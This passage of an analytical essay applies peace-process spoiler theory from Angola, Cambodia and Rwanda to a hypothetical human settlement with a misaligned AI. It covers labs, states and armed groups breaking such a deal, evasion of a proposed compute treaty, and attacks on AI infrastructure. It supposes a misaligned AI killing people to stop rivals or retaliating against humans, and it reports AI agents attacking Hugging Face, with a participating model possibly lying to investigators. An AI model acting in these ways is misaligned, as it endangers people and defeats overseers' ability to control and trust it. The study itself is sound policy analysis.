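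China had been the Khmer Rouge's main patron, and some Thai generals were helping it sell gems and timber across the border. The Chinese and Thai governments accepted a non-binding UN resolution on sanctions and then publicly backed the election. The Khmer Rouge increased its attacks in March and April but did not launch an offensive against the election. The movement split in 1996, and in June 1997 soldiers who wanted to end the war overthrew its leader, Pol Pot.

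Stedman counts this as a success, but it had a serious drawback. The election could not go ahead without the State of Cambodia, so Akashi did little when its police beat and murdered members of the opposition. The State of Cambodia's party lost the election anyway, then organised riots and threatened secession. The UN accepted a deal that gave the party more power than its share of the vote justified. In July 1997 its leader, Hun Sen, attacked his coalition partners and drove their leader into exile. Stedman classes the State of Cambodia as a greedy spoiler and its treatment as another failure of inducement.

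### Rwanda: one threat and two spoilers

The UN force in Rwanda was smaller than the Arusha Accords had called for and smaller than its commander, General Roméo Dallaire, thought he needed. On 11 January 1994 he told UN headquarters that a government defector had described militias trained to commit genocide, lists of Hutu moderates to murder, and a plan to kill Belgian peacekeepers so that the UN would leave. Dallaire asked permission to search for hidden weapons. Headquarters told him to search only with the local authorities, some of whom the defector had implicated.

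President Habyarimana had still not installed the power-sharing government. In late March the UN, urged by the United States, threatened to withdraw its peacekeepers unless the parties carried out the accords. The Security Council repeated the warning on 5 April, and the next day Habyarimana agreed to install the government. Assassins killed him as he returned to the capital that night. The Presidential Guard and the CDR immediately began murdering moderate politicians, and their militias began killing Tutsi across the country. The Guard also killed ten Belgian peacekeepers, and the UN reduced its force.

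The threat to withdraw the UN worked on Habyarimana because he wanted it to stay. The CDR wanted the UN to leave, so withdrawal would have rewarded it. American officials had assumed that Habyarimana and the extremists were united and that he would bring his followers with him. Stedman concludes that threatening to withdraw can work only if all the parties are equally at fault and want the settlement to succeed.

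Dallaire had reported the plan for genocide more than two months before the threat, so at most the threat emboldened the CDR by showing how weak the UN's commitment was. But according to the January warning, the militias would attack when the new government took office. By making Habyarimana agree to install that government, the UN brought that moment closer without doing anything to protect the people on the lists.

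### Motive or opportunity?

The political scientists Kelly Greenhill and Solomon Major objected in 2007 that Stedman's theory has the causation backwards. *Reconciling Actor-Based and Context-Based Theories*, a student essay on E-International Relations, quotes them and summarizes their argument. Each party to a conflict considers how likely it is to improve its position by acting alone and how much risk it will accept. Any party will become greedy if its prospects are good enough. The outcomes possible at the time therefore determine what type of spoiler appears, so custodians should study the distribution of power more than leaders' personalities.

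A formal model in *civil war termination* (2013) supports a similar conclusion. In it, a government and a rebel group can share power at any time, but doing so is a lottery in which either side may end up with full control or be eliminated. Both may prefer to keep fighting in the hope that the war turns in their favour. The model suggests that civil wars tend to end after a large shock to one side's power or its tolerance of losses, such as the loss of a foreign sponsor.

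The two theories are closer than they look, because Stedman's greedy spoiler behaves as Greenhill and Major expect every party to behave. The main disagreement is over his other two types. Stedman thinks some parties would keep their aims limited even if they had a chance of total victory, and others would fight on with almost no chance of winning.

His own facts allow a rough test of the opportunity argument, and Angola and Mozambique fit it well. Savimbi had a disciplined army, a weak opponent and diamonds. Dhlakama had several thousand troops in reserve, too few to win quickly, and a patron that wanted peace. Mozambique had no valuable commodity that he could easily sell to pay for a war. But these cases cannot settle the argument, because Dhlakama, the supposedly limited spoiler, was also the one without money, and we don't know what he would have done with Savimbi's diamonds.

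RENAMO, still led by Dhlakama, returned to low-level fighting in 2013, which suggests his aims were less fixed than the label "limited" implies. UNITA made peace within weeks of Savimbi's death in 2002. This supports Stedman's view that a change of leader can change a party, although UNITA's army was already close to defeat.

The Khmer Rouge is harder for Greenhill and Major to explain. It had lost China's aid, its rivals had committed themselves to an election, and it had little prospect of taking power, yet it kept fighting until it broke apart. Opportunity explains how it could fund the fighting, since it sold gems and timber, but less easily why it wanted to fight. A defender of their view could answer that peace looked dangerous too. When a Khmer Rouge spokesman tried to open an office in the capital in 1991, rioters instigated by the State of Cambodia attacked him.

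Rwanda offers the closest comparison, because Habyarimana and the CDR faced the same UN threat in the same week and did opposite things. Different motives could explain this, but so could the different places the accords gave them, since Habyarimana had a role in the new order and the CDR had none. The opportunity argument can therefore account for the difference if it counts what each party stood to gain from peace as well as from war. It can also help explain why the CDR struck when the UN looked weak, but not why the CDR wanted to exterminate the Tutsi.

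On this evidence, opportunity is the better guide to how much damage a spoiler will do, while motive matters more for whether any concession would satisfy it. A custodian who is unsure of motive can still start with opportunity, because troops, money and foreign backers are easier to observe than intentions, and removing them helps against every type of spoiler. In both of the cases Stedman counts as successes, outside support for the spoiler had ended or fallen sharply.

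### When the label comes after the event

If observers call a group a "total spoiler" only after it has refused every offer, the claim that total spoilers cannot be bought off is true by definition and gives a custodian no guidance. Stedman says, however, that he judged each spoiler's type from evidence of its intentions at the time.

This is convincing for the CDR. Dallaire's warning came almost three months before the genocide, and extremists had openly called for the extermination of the Tutsi. The contemporary evidence on the Khmer Rouge is also good. In July 1992, ten months before the election, Akashi wrote to the secretary-general that the group's conduct showed it was not sincerely committed to the peace process.

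The other labels are less secure. Stedman calls Savimbi greedy, but he also writes that Savimbi's personality led him to see the war in all-or-nothing terms, which is how Stedman defines a total spoiler. Experienced observers of Mozambique disputed the view that Dhlakama's aims were limited. If RENAMO had returned to war in 1994, its record of atrocities would have made "total" seem the obvious label. Stedman says the UN's threat forced Habyarimana to reveal that he was a limited spoiler who preferred peace. But he died within hours of making his promise, and an insincere signatory would have made the same one under that pressure.

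Calling a party a spoiler can also hide a reasonable complaint. GSDRC points out that parties called spoilers may have rational objections to a peace process and may want to make it fairer. Even the Khmer Rouge was right that the UN did not control the State of Cambodia, as the murders of opposition members showed.

Akashi's method avoided some of this difficulty. He asked whether the UN could meet each demand and still preserve the agreement it was there to protect. That was easier to judge than what Pol Pot wanted. He also left the Khmer Rouge free to rejoin, which did little harm if the group was a total spoiler and would have mattered a great deal if it was not.

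Custodians often have their own reasons to misjudge a spoiler. American officials who had known Savimbi for years were unwilling to blame him, and the French military had close ties to Rwanda's Presidential Guard. Ogutcu-Fu argues that states go on influencing their wartime allies. If so, such ties can also be useful when the patron wants peace. Stedman adds that mediators who have spent years on an agreement tend to assume that every spoiler is open to negotiation, because otherwise they would have nothing left to do.

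### What guarantors and peacekeepers add

A party may break an agreement because it is afraid to disarm first, and an outside guarantee is meant to remove that fear. Walter found that only a third of negotiations to end civil wars between 1940 and 1992 led to a settlement that the parties carried out. Combatants almost always went back to war unless a third party enforced or verified the terms.

This pattern does not prove that the guarantees kept the peace, because outside powers may prefer to guarantee agreements that already look likely to last. Stedman also objects to theories in which fear is the only reason for breaking a deal, because a guarantee does nothing to curb ambition. In the negotiations over Angola, UNITA asked for a large UN force with an active mandate and the government resisted, yet it was UNITA that later went back to war.

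Research on peacekeeping has the opposite selection problem if missions go to the most dangerous places. In an invented example, 50 difficult agreements each have a 60% chance of failing without peacekeepers, and 50 easy ones each have a 20% chance. Peacekeepers go to 40 of the difficult cases and 10 of the easy ones, and halve the risk in each. Of the 50 agreements with peacekeepers, 13 would fail (26%), compared with 14 of the 50 without them (28%). A simple comparison of these rates would suggest that peacekeepers make almost no difference, even though they halve the risk.

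In *Does Peacekeeping Work?* (2008), Page Fortna first studied where peacekeepers go and found that they tend to go where peace is hardest to keep. After adjusting for the difficulty of each case, she estimated that their presence cuts the risk of another war by more than half. In a 2008 article, Michael Gilligan and Ernest Sergenti matched conflicts that had UN missions with similar ones that did not. They also found that missions helped peace last after a war, but found no effect on wars still in progress. More recently, Lisa Hultman and colleagues counted the personnel in each mission and found fewer battle deaths during civil wars when the UN sent more armed troops, so the size and type of a mission may matter more than whether there is one.

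None of these methods can adjust for unmeasured factors, such as how much the parties want peace. The UN usually deploys with the parties' consent, and those that consent may be more sincere than those that refuse. If so, some of the effect that the studies attribute to peacekeepers comes from the parties' sincerity. The estimates also average across all causes of renewed war, so they do not show how well peacekeepers deal with spoilers.

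In Rwanda, the signatories expected more protection than they got. They left the CDR out of the agreement, against the advice of the United States and France, hoping that a strong UN force would neutralise the extremists. The UN had just failed in Somalia and had no intention of sending one. Had the signatories known this, they might have looked for another way to deal with the CDR or delayed the accords until they could defend them.

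### Restraint from inside a movement

Foreign peacekeepers usually know much less about a faction than the people who used to fight beside it. Own-side policing relies on those people, and research on restraint in militant groups gives some idea of how it works. Busher, Holbrook and Macklin (2021), in *How the “Internal Brakes” on Violent Escalation Work and Fail*, start from the observation that few groups are as violent as they could be. They use the term "internal brakes" for the ways members set and maintain limits on their own group's violence.

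They studied three British movements: jihadists from 2001 to 2016, the far right in the 1990s, and animal liberation activists from the mid-1970s to the end of the 1990s. In court documents, memoirs and the movements' own publications, they looked for members who defended an existing limit, resisted a move to greater violence, or tried something less violent. They found five kinds of reasoning behind these efforts:

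- Strategic: more violence would not work or would backfire.
- Moral: a particular target or method would be wrong.
- Identity: violence of this sort is not what people like us do.
- Views of outsiders: some supposed enemies are potential allies, or at least no threat to the group's existence.
- Organisational: the group has rules and habits that make restraint easier.

The brakes depend on events outside the group. In 1993 the far-right British National Party (BNP) won a local council seat in east London. The victory strengthened members who wanted to concentrate on elections, and from 1994 the party phased out its street activity. It also banned Combat 18, a group it had formed to protect its members from anti-fascists. Combat 18 then became more violent, because the party's moderates had less influence over it. Bueno de Mesquita's model also predicts more violence when moderates leave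 an armed movement to the extremists. Expelling a violent faction may protect the reputation of those who remain but also cut the faction off from the people best placed to restrain it.

A government can unintentionally weaken a movement's internal brakes. In the early 1980s some animal liberation activists replaced secret raids on laboratories with mass daytime invasions, which involved much less damage and theft. The authorities responded with mass arrests and heavy sentences. The activists decided that the penalties for the open tactic were too severe, and the movement went back towards clandestine action.

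Rivalry between groups can lead some of them to stress restraint, whereas Kydd and Walter's idea of outbidding might suggest that it always makes them more violent. When the Islamic State was gaining followers through extreme violence, al-Qaeda's leaders stressed the moral limits on violence to distinguish themselves from it. The British group al-Muhajiroun reacted in the opposite way. It had avoided illegal activity so that it could keep preaching, but it dropped this caution after the Islamic State declared a caliphate.

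Busher and colleagues did not try to measure how common these brakes are or how well they work. None of their three movements was a party to a peace agreement, and they name Northern Ireland as the obvious next case to study. They also leave open what happens to the brakes when a group splits. That is the most important question for own-side policing after a settlement, because a splinter faction consists of people who have already rejected their former leaders' arguments. Threats and pressure from families and neighbours may still influence them, but appeals to strategy or shared identity will probably have less effect.

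### The remedies compared

Apart from the peacekeeping studies, most of the evidence in this table comes from one or two cases, and in nearly all of those cases custodians used several remedies at once.

| Remedy | How it works | Best evidence | Where it failed | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inducement | Meets demands for safety, money or recognition | RENAMO | UNITA; the State of Cambodia | A spoiler with limited aims and no other income, and a firm limit on concessions |
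| Socialization | Rewards and punishes a party according to agreed rules | RENAMO, together with inducement | Al-Muhajiroun and similar groups were never offered it, and no case tests it alone | Time, and outside powers that all apply the same rules |
| Going ahead without the spoiler | Takes away its veto and protects those who comply | The Khmer Rouge | Made the UN dependent on the State of Cambodia | Troops to protect the process, and patrons who support it |
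| Threatening to withdraw | Makes the parties fear losing outside help | Brief progress in Mozambique in 1993 | Rwanda | Spoilers who all want the custodian to stay, and a believable threat |
| Military force | Defeats the spoiler or makes it back down | NATO's air strikes in Bosnia, if the Bosnian Serbs count as spoilers | Somalia; Sri Lanka | A custodian willing to fight and able to win |
| Cutting off money and patrons | Reduces what the spoiler can do, whatever its motive | The Khmer Rouge; RENAMO | UNITA; Colombia | Cooperation from neighbours, and control over trade in valuable goods |
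| Guarantees and peacekeepers | Reduce the fear of disarming and deter attacks | Fortna's estimate that they cut the risk of renewed war by more than half | Rwanda; Angola | Enough troops, and a mandate that matches what the signatories expect |
| Own-side policing | Uses a movement's own knowledge, influence and threats | Northern Ireland, though its share of the credit is unclear | The BNP and Combat 18; the Oslo period | Leaders who can reach the dissidents and want to stop them |
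| Independent attribution | Shows whether the signatories were behind an attack | Northern Ireland | Gaza, where findings have rarely changed behaviour | Access to evidence, the trust of both sides, and consequences for breaches |

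## How could a lone lab, state or militia break a settlement with an AI?

The custodians in Stedman's cases knew who their spoilers were and could make them offers or threats. Nobody can yet name the opponents of a settlement with an AI, but several kinds of actor would have the means to break one. A lab could build a system the settlement forbade. A government could do the same on a larger scale, refuse to take part, or use force. An armed group could attack the machines and people the settlement relied on. Predictions of how any of them would behave rest on inference from the promises labs have made so far, a proposed treaty among governments, and recent violence against people and infrastructure connected with AI.

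### A laboratory that builds a rival

An AI that agreed to live with humans would probably want a promise that they would not build its replacement. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) suggest in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that a misaligned AI might deliberately wipe people out to stop them from making powerful competitors. The researchers work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the race to superintelligence. If they are right, training a banned rival may be the most dangerous way for a laboratory to break the settlement.

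A laboratory might break the settlement for profit, or because it suspected that another laboratory had already done so. Its managers might also believe that their new model was safe, and that people with a trustworthy AI on their side would no longer need a bargain with an untrustworthy one.

A laboratory could also fail to hand over what humans had promised the AI, such as money or computing power, without anyone deciding to cheat. The company might run short of chips, go bankrupt, or come under new owners who saw no reason to keep the promise. Colombia's land reform similarly fell short even though the state never refused to hand out the land.

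The AI would probably be the first to notice a missing payment, unless the laboratory controlled everything the AI saw, which is the problem Potham raises. But it would have trouble telling whether the laboratory could not pay or had chosen not to. A secret training run might stay hidden for years, but once discovered it would have no innocent explanation.

In either case, the AI would learn little about the other laboratories. It would learn more from what the laboratory's government did next. A government can fine a company, seize its computers or make up the missing payment. If the government did nothing once the facts were known, the AI could reasonably conclude that the government had tolerated the breach.

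### What laboratories promised in 2026

No laboratory has made promises to an AI on this scale, but several have promised the public that they would hold back when their technology became too dangerous. Anthropic used to say it would pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped that pledge in a revised policy effective 24 February 2026. Under the new policy, it will not pause if it lacks a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

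This rule is defensible for a single company, because pausing while rivals continue may only hand the lead to someone less careful. But if every laboratory adopted it, at most one would have to pause at any time, and in a close race none would.

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that companies accept outside evaluators on their premises, coordinate the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperate globally. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match that commitment, and Elon Musk posted "Dario is right", according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion* (2026). Evaluators inside a company would make a secret training run harder to hide, but they could not forbid it. The proposals that would slow development depend on competitors acting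 together.

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagreed three days later, implying that the industry did not need a general slowdown and pointing out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns, as ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Companies can hold back without an agreement. OpenAI also shelved a model that month because it had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). But a company that delays an unreliable product is partly protecting itself and can reverse the decision at any time, whereas a settlement with an AI might require it to give up a system that works well.

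On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord with President Trump. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and has no legal force, as NDTV Profit reported in *‘Robust Internal Control’* (2026). Companies that had disagreed about slowing down two weeks earlier were all able to sign it.

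This record covers less than a year and concerns risks to the public rather than obligations to an AI. It suggests that labs may accept more inspection, but it gives little reason to rely on their restraint when a competitor is close behind.

### Could anyone hide a banned training run?

Scher and colleagues want to replace voluntary restraint with a treaty, led by the United States and China, to prevent superintelligence. They acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will to sign it. No AI would be a party to this treaty, but a settlement with an AI that banned rival systems would face the same practical problem of detecting whether anyone was building one.

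The draft bans training runs that take more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took. American and Chinese inspectors must both approve any run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations before it starts. Smaller runs need no approval. To stop people from evading these limits, the draft forbids anyone to keep more computing power outside a monitored facility than that of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

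A cheat who stayed under the hardware limit, with 16 of these chips running at half their top speed, would need about four years to perform 10²⁴ operations. But training keeps getting more efficient. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of ability fall by two-thirds every year. If that continued for three years, the same 16 chips could train a model as capable as today's 10²⁴-operation model in about eight weeks. After a little over four years, training such a model would take fewer than 10²² operations and would not require approval. The draft therefore bans research that makes training more efficient, as well as large training runs.

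A research ban is harder to verify. Scher and colleagues think a determined intelligence service would most likely notice a large secret project, but they concede that a few researchers with ordinary hardware might be able to pursue a different approach to AI without being noticed. Someone is also more likely to talk if the project is large, and the draft would protect whistleblowers from retaliation and offer them asylum. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each person on a secret project has a 1% chance of reporting it each year. A project with 150 people then has a 78% chance of being exposed within a year, while one with five people has a 5% chance. Even the 78% may be too high, because a laboratory would choose people it expected to keep quiet.

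Close monitoring should reduce breaches of a settlement with an AI, but it would make any remaining breach look worse. A government that tracked every large group of chips could not easily claim ignorance of a banned project. Israelis were less forgiving of attacks once they thought Arafat was strong enough to prevent them, and an AI might likewise be less forgiving of a well-informed government.

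### A government that cheats in secret

Governments have shown a motive to break a settlement. In October 2026 federal prosecutors accused an OpenAI engineer of hiding a recording device in a company conference room. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, said the case showed why "winning the global super intelligence race is a national security prerogative", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here’s what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI* (2026). A government that thinks this way could see a limit on its AI as a limit on its defence, especially if it believed another government was cheating.

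A state could hide a project more easily than a company, because it can put the project on a military base, order its staff to keep silent, and decide what its own regulators investigate. Scher and colleagues name covert state-backed projects in member countries as one of the two main threats to their agreement, along with countries that stay outside it.

Under the draft agreement, once the Executive Council has called for an inspection of a suspect site, the host country must let inspectors in within 24 hours. But the Council must decide by consensus, and it begins with only two members, the United States and China, so either country could veto an inspection of its own territory. The draft partly makes up for this by having both countries run their own intelligence operations to check compliance. A misaligned AI would have no vote on the Council. It might have its own ways of finding out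 what was happening, or it might depend on humans who had reasons to mislead it.

If the AI discovered a secret state programme, it would have good but not conclusive evidence against that government, because a ministry, an army or a provincial government might be protecting the project without the knowledge of the country's leaders. The discovery would be weaker evidence about other governments, which might also have been deceived and so have their own reasons to want the programme closed.

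### A government that never signs

Refusing to join is the only breach that everyone can see. A state that never signed has broken no promise, but it would still be defecting from a settlement meant to cover all of humanity, much as the CDR attacked accords it had no part in making.

Under the draft treaty, the damage would depend on which countries stayed out. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next competitor would probably take a couple of years to catch up.

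A separate analysis by MIRI describes how a country outside such a treaty could weaken it even without building superintelligence. Members would have to pay to monitor that country, and the cost might deter small countries from joining. A member could secretly move forbidden research to the outsider's territory. Few people can advance frontier AI, so the outsider's programme could gain disproportionately if even a few of them moved there. Its companies could also undercut companies that obeyed the rules, which would then have a reason to lobby their governments against the treaty.

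The worst case is that a state tries to build superintelligence, a risk it may take if it thinks it can finish before anyone stops it. Other states would probably try to sabotage the project. But MIRI thinks that if they had their own computing hardware and doubted that sabotage would work, they might abandon the agreement and join the race.

MIRI proposes rewarding members and penalizing outsiders. Members would get access to shared computing clusters for approved uses. Outsiders would face trade restrictions and could not buy advanced chips, so their existing stock would gradually wear out. This seems promising because few companies can make the chips, and only one, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. MIRI's argument is weaker when it cites North Korea as an example of how the world can respond to a country that seeks forbidden technology. North Korea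 left the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and built its weapons, though it suffered crippling sanctions. Scher and colleagues themselves list North Korea, India, Pakistan and Israel as countries that acquired nuclear weapons outside the treaty, and say that a single superintelligence would be as dangerous as a mass nuclear exchange.

If one country openly refused to join a settlement, the AI would at least know about the problem in advance. It might allow for that country's hostility, as Nilsson thinks signatories do when they leave a rebel group out. It could do this only if the country was weak. If the country had a large share of the world's chips, the other humans could not keep their promises, however honest they were.

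### A government that attacks

A government might also attack the AI's data centres or power supply because it thought the settlement was a surrender or saw a chance to win outright. The AI would notice the damage immediately, though it might not know who was responsible. Scher and colleagues mention Stuxnet, a cyberweapon reportedly made by the United States and Israel that destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges in 2010.

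An attack could also come from a state that supports the settlement. The draft treaty allows any member with credible evidence of a superintelligence project to act against the project, first with measures such as sanctions and, as a last resort, with cyberattacks or military strikes on the hardware. Other members promise not to treat a proportionate strike as aggression. The Council reviews the action, but the member does not need its approval beforehand.

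If a rule like this remained in force after a settlement with an AI, the two agreements could conflict. One government might conclude that a data centre the settlement let the AI keep was an illegal superintelligence project, and attack it. The government would believe it was enforcing the law, but the AI would have lost its data centre to people who had promised to leave it alone. The draft does require the attacker to publish a statement of its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. This might help an AI tell a limited strike from the start of a war, if the AI believed the statement.

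### Arson in Berlin and an attack on Sam Altman's home

Armed groups and individuals have fewer options. They probably could not build a rival AI, but they could attack power lines, data centres or the people carrying out a settlement. Two incidents in 2026 give some idea of what such attacks might look like, though neither involved a settlement with an AI, so neither was spoiling in Stedman's sense.

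On 3 January arsonists burned power cables in south-west Berlin, cutting off about 45,000 households and 2,200 businesses. Most had no electricity until 7 January, in what was reportedly the city's longest blackout since the Second World War (Computer Weekly, *Berlin anarchists cite AI in attack on key energy infrastructure*). A far-left group called the Vulkangruppe, or Volcano Group, claimed the attack and said its targets were the fossil fuel economy and "energy-guzzling" technologies such as AI. AI was only the latest grievance of people using that name, who have claimed acts of sabotage since 2011 over causes that include military railways, nuclear transport and Tesla.

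Police could not tell from the name who had set the fire. Federal prosecutors opened a terrorism investigation within three days (DW, 2026), and on 27 January the government offered €1 million for information leading to arrests (Malay Mail, 2026). People who said they belonged to the original group of 2011 had published their own statement. In March police carried out raids aimed at four named suspects, but these concerned an earlier blackout, in September 2025 (The Local, *German police launch raids in probe into Berlin blackout*, 2026).

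In the other incident, somebody threw a petrol bomb at the gate of Sam Altman's San Francisco home at about 4 a.m. on 10 April. Authorities allege that a 20-year-old Texan threw it, then went to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn down the building and kill anyone inside (Fox LA, *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO’s home*). According to court filings, he had warned in writing of humanity's "impending extinction". In May he pleaded not guilty to state charges of attempted murder and attempted arson. His lawyer said he had been having a mental health crisis and had not meant to hurt anyone (AP, *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home pleads not guilty*, 2026).

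He also faces federal explosives and firearms charges, and the explosives charge carries five to 20 years in prison. The Justice Department's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges* (2026) notes that he is presumed innocent. A state judge ordered him held until trial as a danger to the public but accepted that he might be seriously mentally ill, Courthouse News reported. On 8 July the court scheduled a preliminary hearing for 19 August. His lawyer said he was in acute psychosis at the time of the alleged attack and was receiving treatment, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

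The attacker may not have acted alone. Maxwell (2026) reports in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* that police were trying to identify a woman who had phoned the suspect's hotel to ask for a late checkout.

### Protest is not sabotage

Fortune's *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026) reports that PauseAI, which campaigns against the development of more powerful AI, said the suspect had posted about 34 messages on its online forum but had no role in the organisation. None of the messages explicitly called for violence. The article also reports that the Future of Life Institute, another critic of the industry, said violence had no place in the debate.

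Abrams (2026), in *To Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence, Strengthen Democracy*, gives another example of the difference between protest and violence. In April a gunman fired 13 shots at the house of an Indianapolis councilman who had backed a data centre, and left a note opposing data centres. Many residents had spoken out against the same project. Abrams believes anti-technology violence is accelerating, but she cites a handful of incidents rather than a count over time. She warns that American law enforcement has begun to monitor local opposition to data centres as a possible security threat. She recommends that police look narrowly for signs of violent intent, and that politicians respond to the complaints.

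This distinction would matter even more after a settlement with an AI. Millions of people might object to the terms, and most of them would vote, march or go to court. They might also be right that the terms were bad. A government that treated all objectors as spoilers would lose the help of people who might otherwise report a plot, and it could give the violent minority a better argument.

Nobody can say whether today's anti-AI militants would support or oppose a settlement. A person who fears extinction might see it as a surrender to AI, or as the best available way to survive. The Volcano Group would presumably object to any bargain that gave an AI more power stations and data centres.

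The AI could learn very little about other humans from an attack like the one in Berlin, because no government had promised that it could stop every arsonist. It could learn more from the investigation. A terrorism inquiry and a €1 million reward suggest that the government wants to catch the attackers. But governments sometimes use armed groups as proxies, as Israel is said to do with militias in Gaza, and an AI might suspect that a supposed fanatic was working for a state. If the attackers stayed unknown for months, the AI could not rule this out.

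### Defectors who mean well

Some of these people would think they were helping. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg consider a group whose members all want the common good, and any one of whom can take an action that affects everybody. Each member judges separately, and with some error, whether the action would do more good than harm. Only one member needs to act, so the decision effectively belongs to whoever is most optimistic about the action. The group will therefore act too often, even if its members judge correctly on average, and the problem gets worse as the group grows.

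Suppose several actors, none of them selfish or unusually foolish, each estimate the effect of breaking a settlement. The breach would in fact be harmful, and the harm is twice as large as the typical error (one standard deviation) in their estimates. If the errors follow a bell curve, each actor has about a 2.3% chance of wrongly concluding that a breach would do good. The chance that at least one actor makes this mistake is 11% with five actors, 37% with 20, and 90% with 100.

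Some real defectors would have bad motives, and others would disagree about what is good rather than about the facts. But this kind of overconfidence is easy to find. The Volcano Group called its sabotage socially beneficial. Five days after the attack, it expressed regret for the effect on ordinary Berliners and said it would have waited for warmer weather if it had known the full consequences.

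Bostrom and his co-authors recommend that people who could act alone give weight to the judgment of others who could do the same. They can do this by pooling information first, accepting a group decision, or asking why nobody else has gone ahead. If 19 other laboratories have the same facts and have kept to the settlement, the twentieth should suspect that it has overestimated the benefits of a breach. This advice would have no effect on a laboratory that only wants the profit. It could also silence the one person who has noticed that the AI is cheating, so a settlement would need some way to hear from that person before anyone acted alone.

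### Twenty actors over ten years

Even if each actor is unlikely to defect, the combined risk to the settlement can be very high. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 20 laboratories, governments and armed groups could defect, and that each has an independent 2% chance of doing so in any year. The chance that all 20 keep the settlement for a year is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%, so the chance of at least one defection in the first year is about 33%. Over ten years, that chance rises to 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98%.

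Even if chip controls left only five actors able to defect, the chance that at least one of them would do so within ten years would still be 64%. With all 20 actors, that chance would fall to 10% only if each one's yearly risk of defecting were about one in 1,900. Few governments or companies are that reliable, and nobody could measure such a small risk. A settlement that ended at the first breach would therefore be very unlikely to last a decade, so its designers would need to plan for breaches as well as try to prevent them.

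### When defections come together

The actors would not really be independent. An election, a war, a rumour that the AI was cheating, or a discovery that made training much cheaper could tempt many of them to defect at once. In the extreme case, all 20 defect in the same year or none does. If the chance that they all defect is 2% each year, the chance of any defection within ten years is 18%, compared with 98% if they acted independently, but a defection would leave none of them keeping the settlement.

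A less extreme example may be more realistic. Suppose one year in ten is a crisis, in which each actor has an 11% chance of defecting, compared with 1% in every other year. Each actor's average is still 2%, but in a given year the chance of at least one defection falls from 33% to 25%, while the chance of three or more rises from 0.7% to about 4%.

Defections may also spread from one actor to another. If MIRI is right that a dash by one state could lead others to give up on the agreement, the first breach would matter mainly for its effect on those who had kept their word. But the reaction to Omagh suggests that an appalling breach can also make further ones less likely for a time.

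Defection risks can also be correlated because we don't know how loyal people are. Perhaps every actor has a yearly risk of 0.2%, or perhaps every actor has a yearly risk of 3.8%. If the two possibilities are equally likely, each actor's average risk is still 2%, but the chance of a defection within ten years is about 66% instead of 98%. A few years without a defection would be good evidence that the lower risk is the right one.

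An AI that saw three breaches in one year would have to decide whether the defectors had coordinated. If it assumed that humans acted independently of one another, it would expect such a year less than once in a century and might well suspect a conspiracy. If it understood that a single scare can prompt many people to defect, it would treat the breaches as weaker evidence of a conspiracy, though it would still have to deal with them.

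## Which lessons from peace processes carry over to a settlement with an AI?

A settlement with an AI would probably be breached at least once within a decade, so it would need ways to survive breaches as well as prevent them. The remedies that have protected peace agreements could help, but each depends on people or institutions that would have to be in place first, and few of them are.

### Would people punish someone for cheating an AI?

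Own-side policing here would mean humans stopping or punishing other humans who broke the settlement. Governments have courts and regulators for this, and laboratories employ people who might recognise the signs of a rival's secret training run, much as the Provisional IRA knew who its dissidents were. But governments and laboratories may be unwilling to act.

*The Influence of Social Relationships on Third-Party Punishment* discusses experiments in which a bystander sees one person harm another and can punish the offender. Bystanders tend to punish more when an outsider harms a member of their own group, because they think they could be next. They feel less threatened, and so have less reason to punish, when a member of their group harms an outsider. Most people would see an AI as an outsider.

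The 2026 taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs applies similar reasoning to property. People may not believe that an AI has interests worth protecting, or may not fear that someone who robs an AI will rob them next.

But if the AI was strong enough to fight back, cheating it would endanger bystanders too. People who expected it to retaliate against humans in general would have a selfish reason to want the cheater punished. That motive would be strongest for breaches that the public heard about and found frightening. Few people would care about a missed payment unless they had a stake in it. If the AI had chosen to send its money to charities, for example, the charities would complain when the money stopped.

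Governments might also prefer not to eliminate the defectors entirely. In Bueno de Mesquita's model, moderates keep their concessions only while the other side needs their help against extremists. A government whose main value to an AI was its control over other humans would likewise risk losing its concessions once the defectors were gone.

### Who would investigate a breach?

Joint attribution would require investigators whom neither side could intimidate or fool, with access to laboratories, military sites and the AI's own logs. The closest investigation so far is much more modest. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems.

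Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that the three investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that took part in the attack, because they had far too much data to read themselves. They noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident that they would have caught any.

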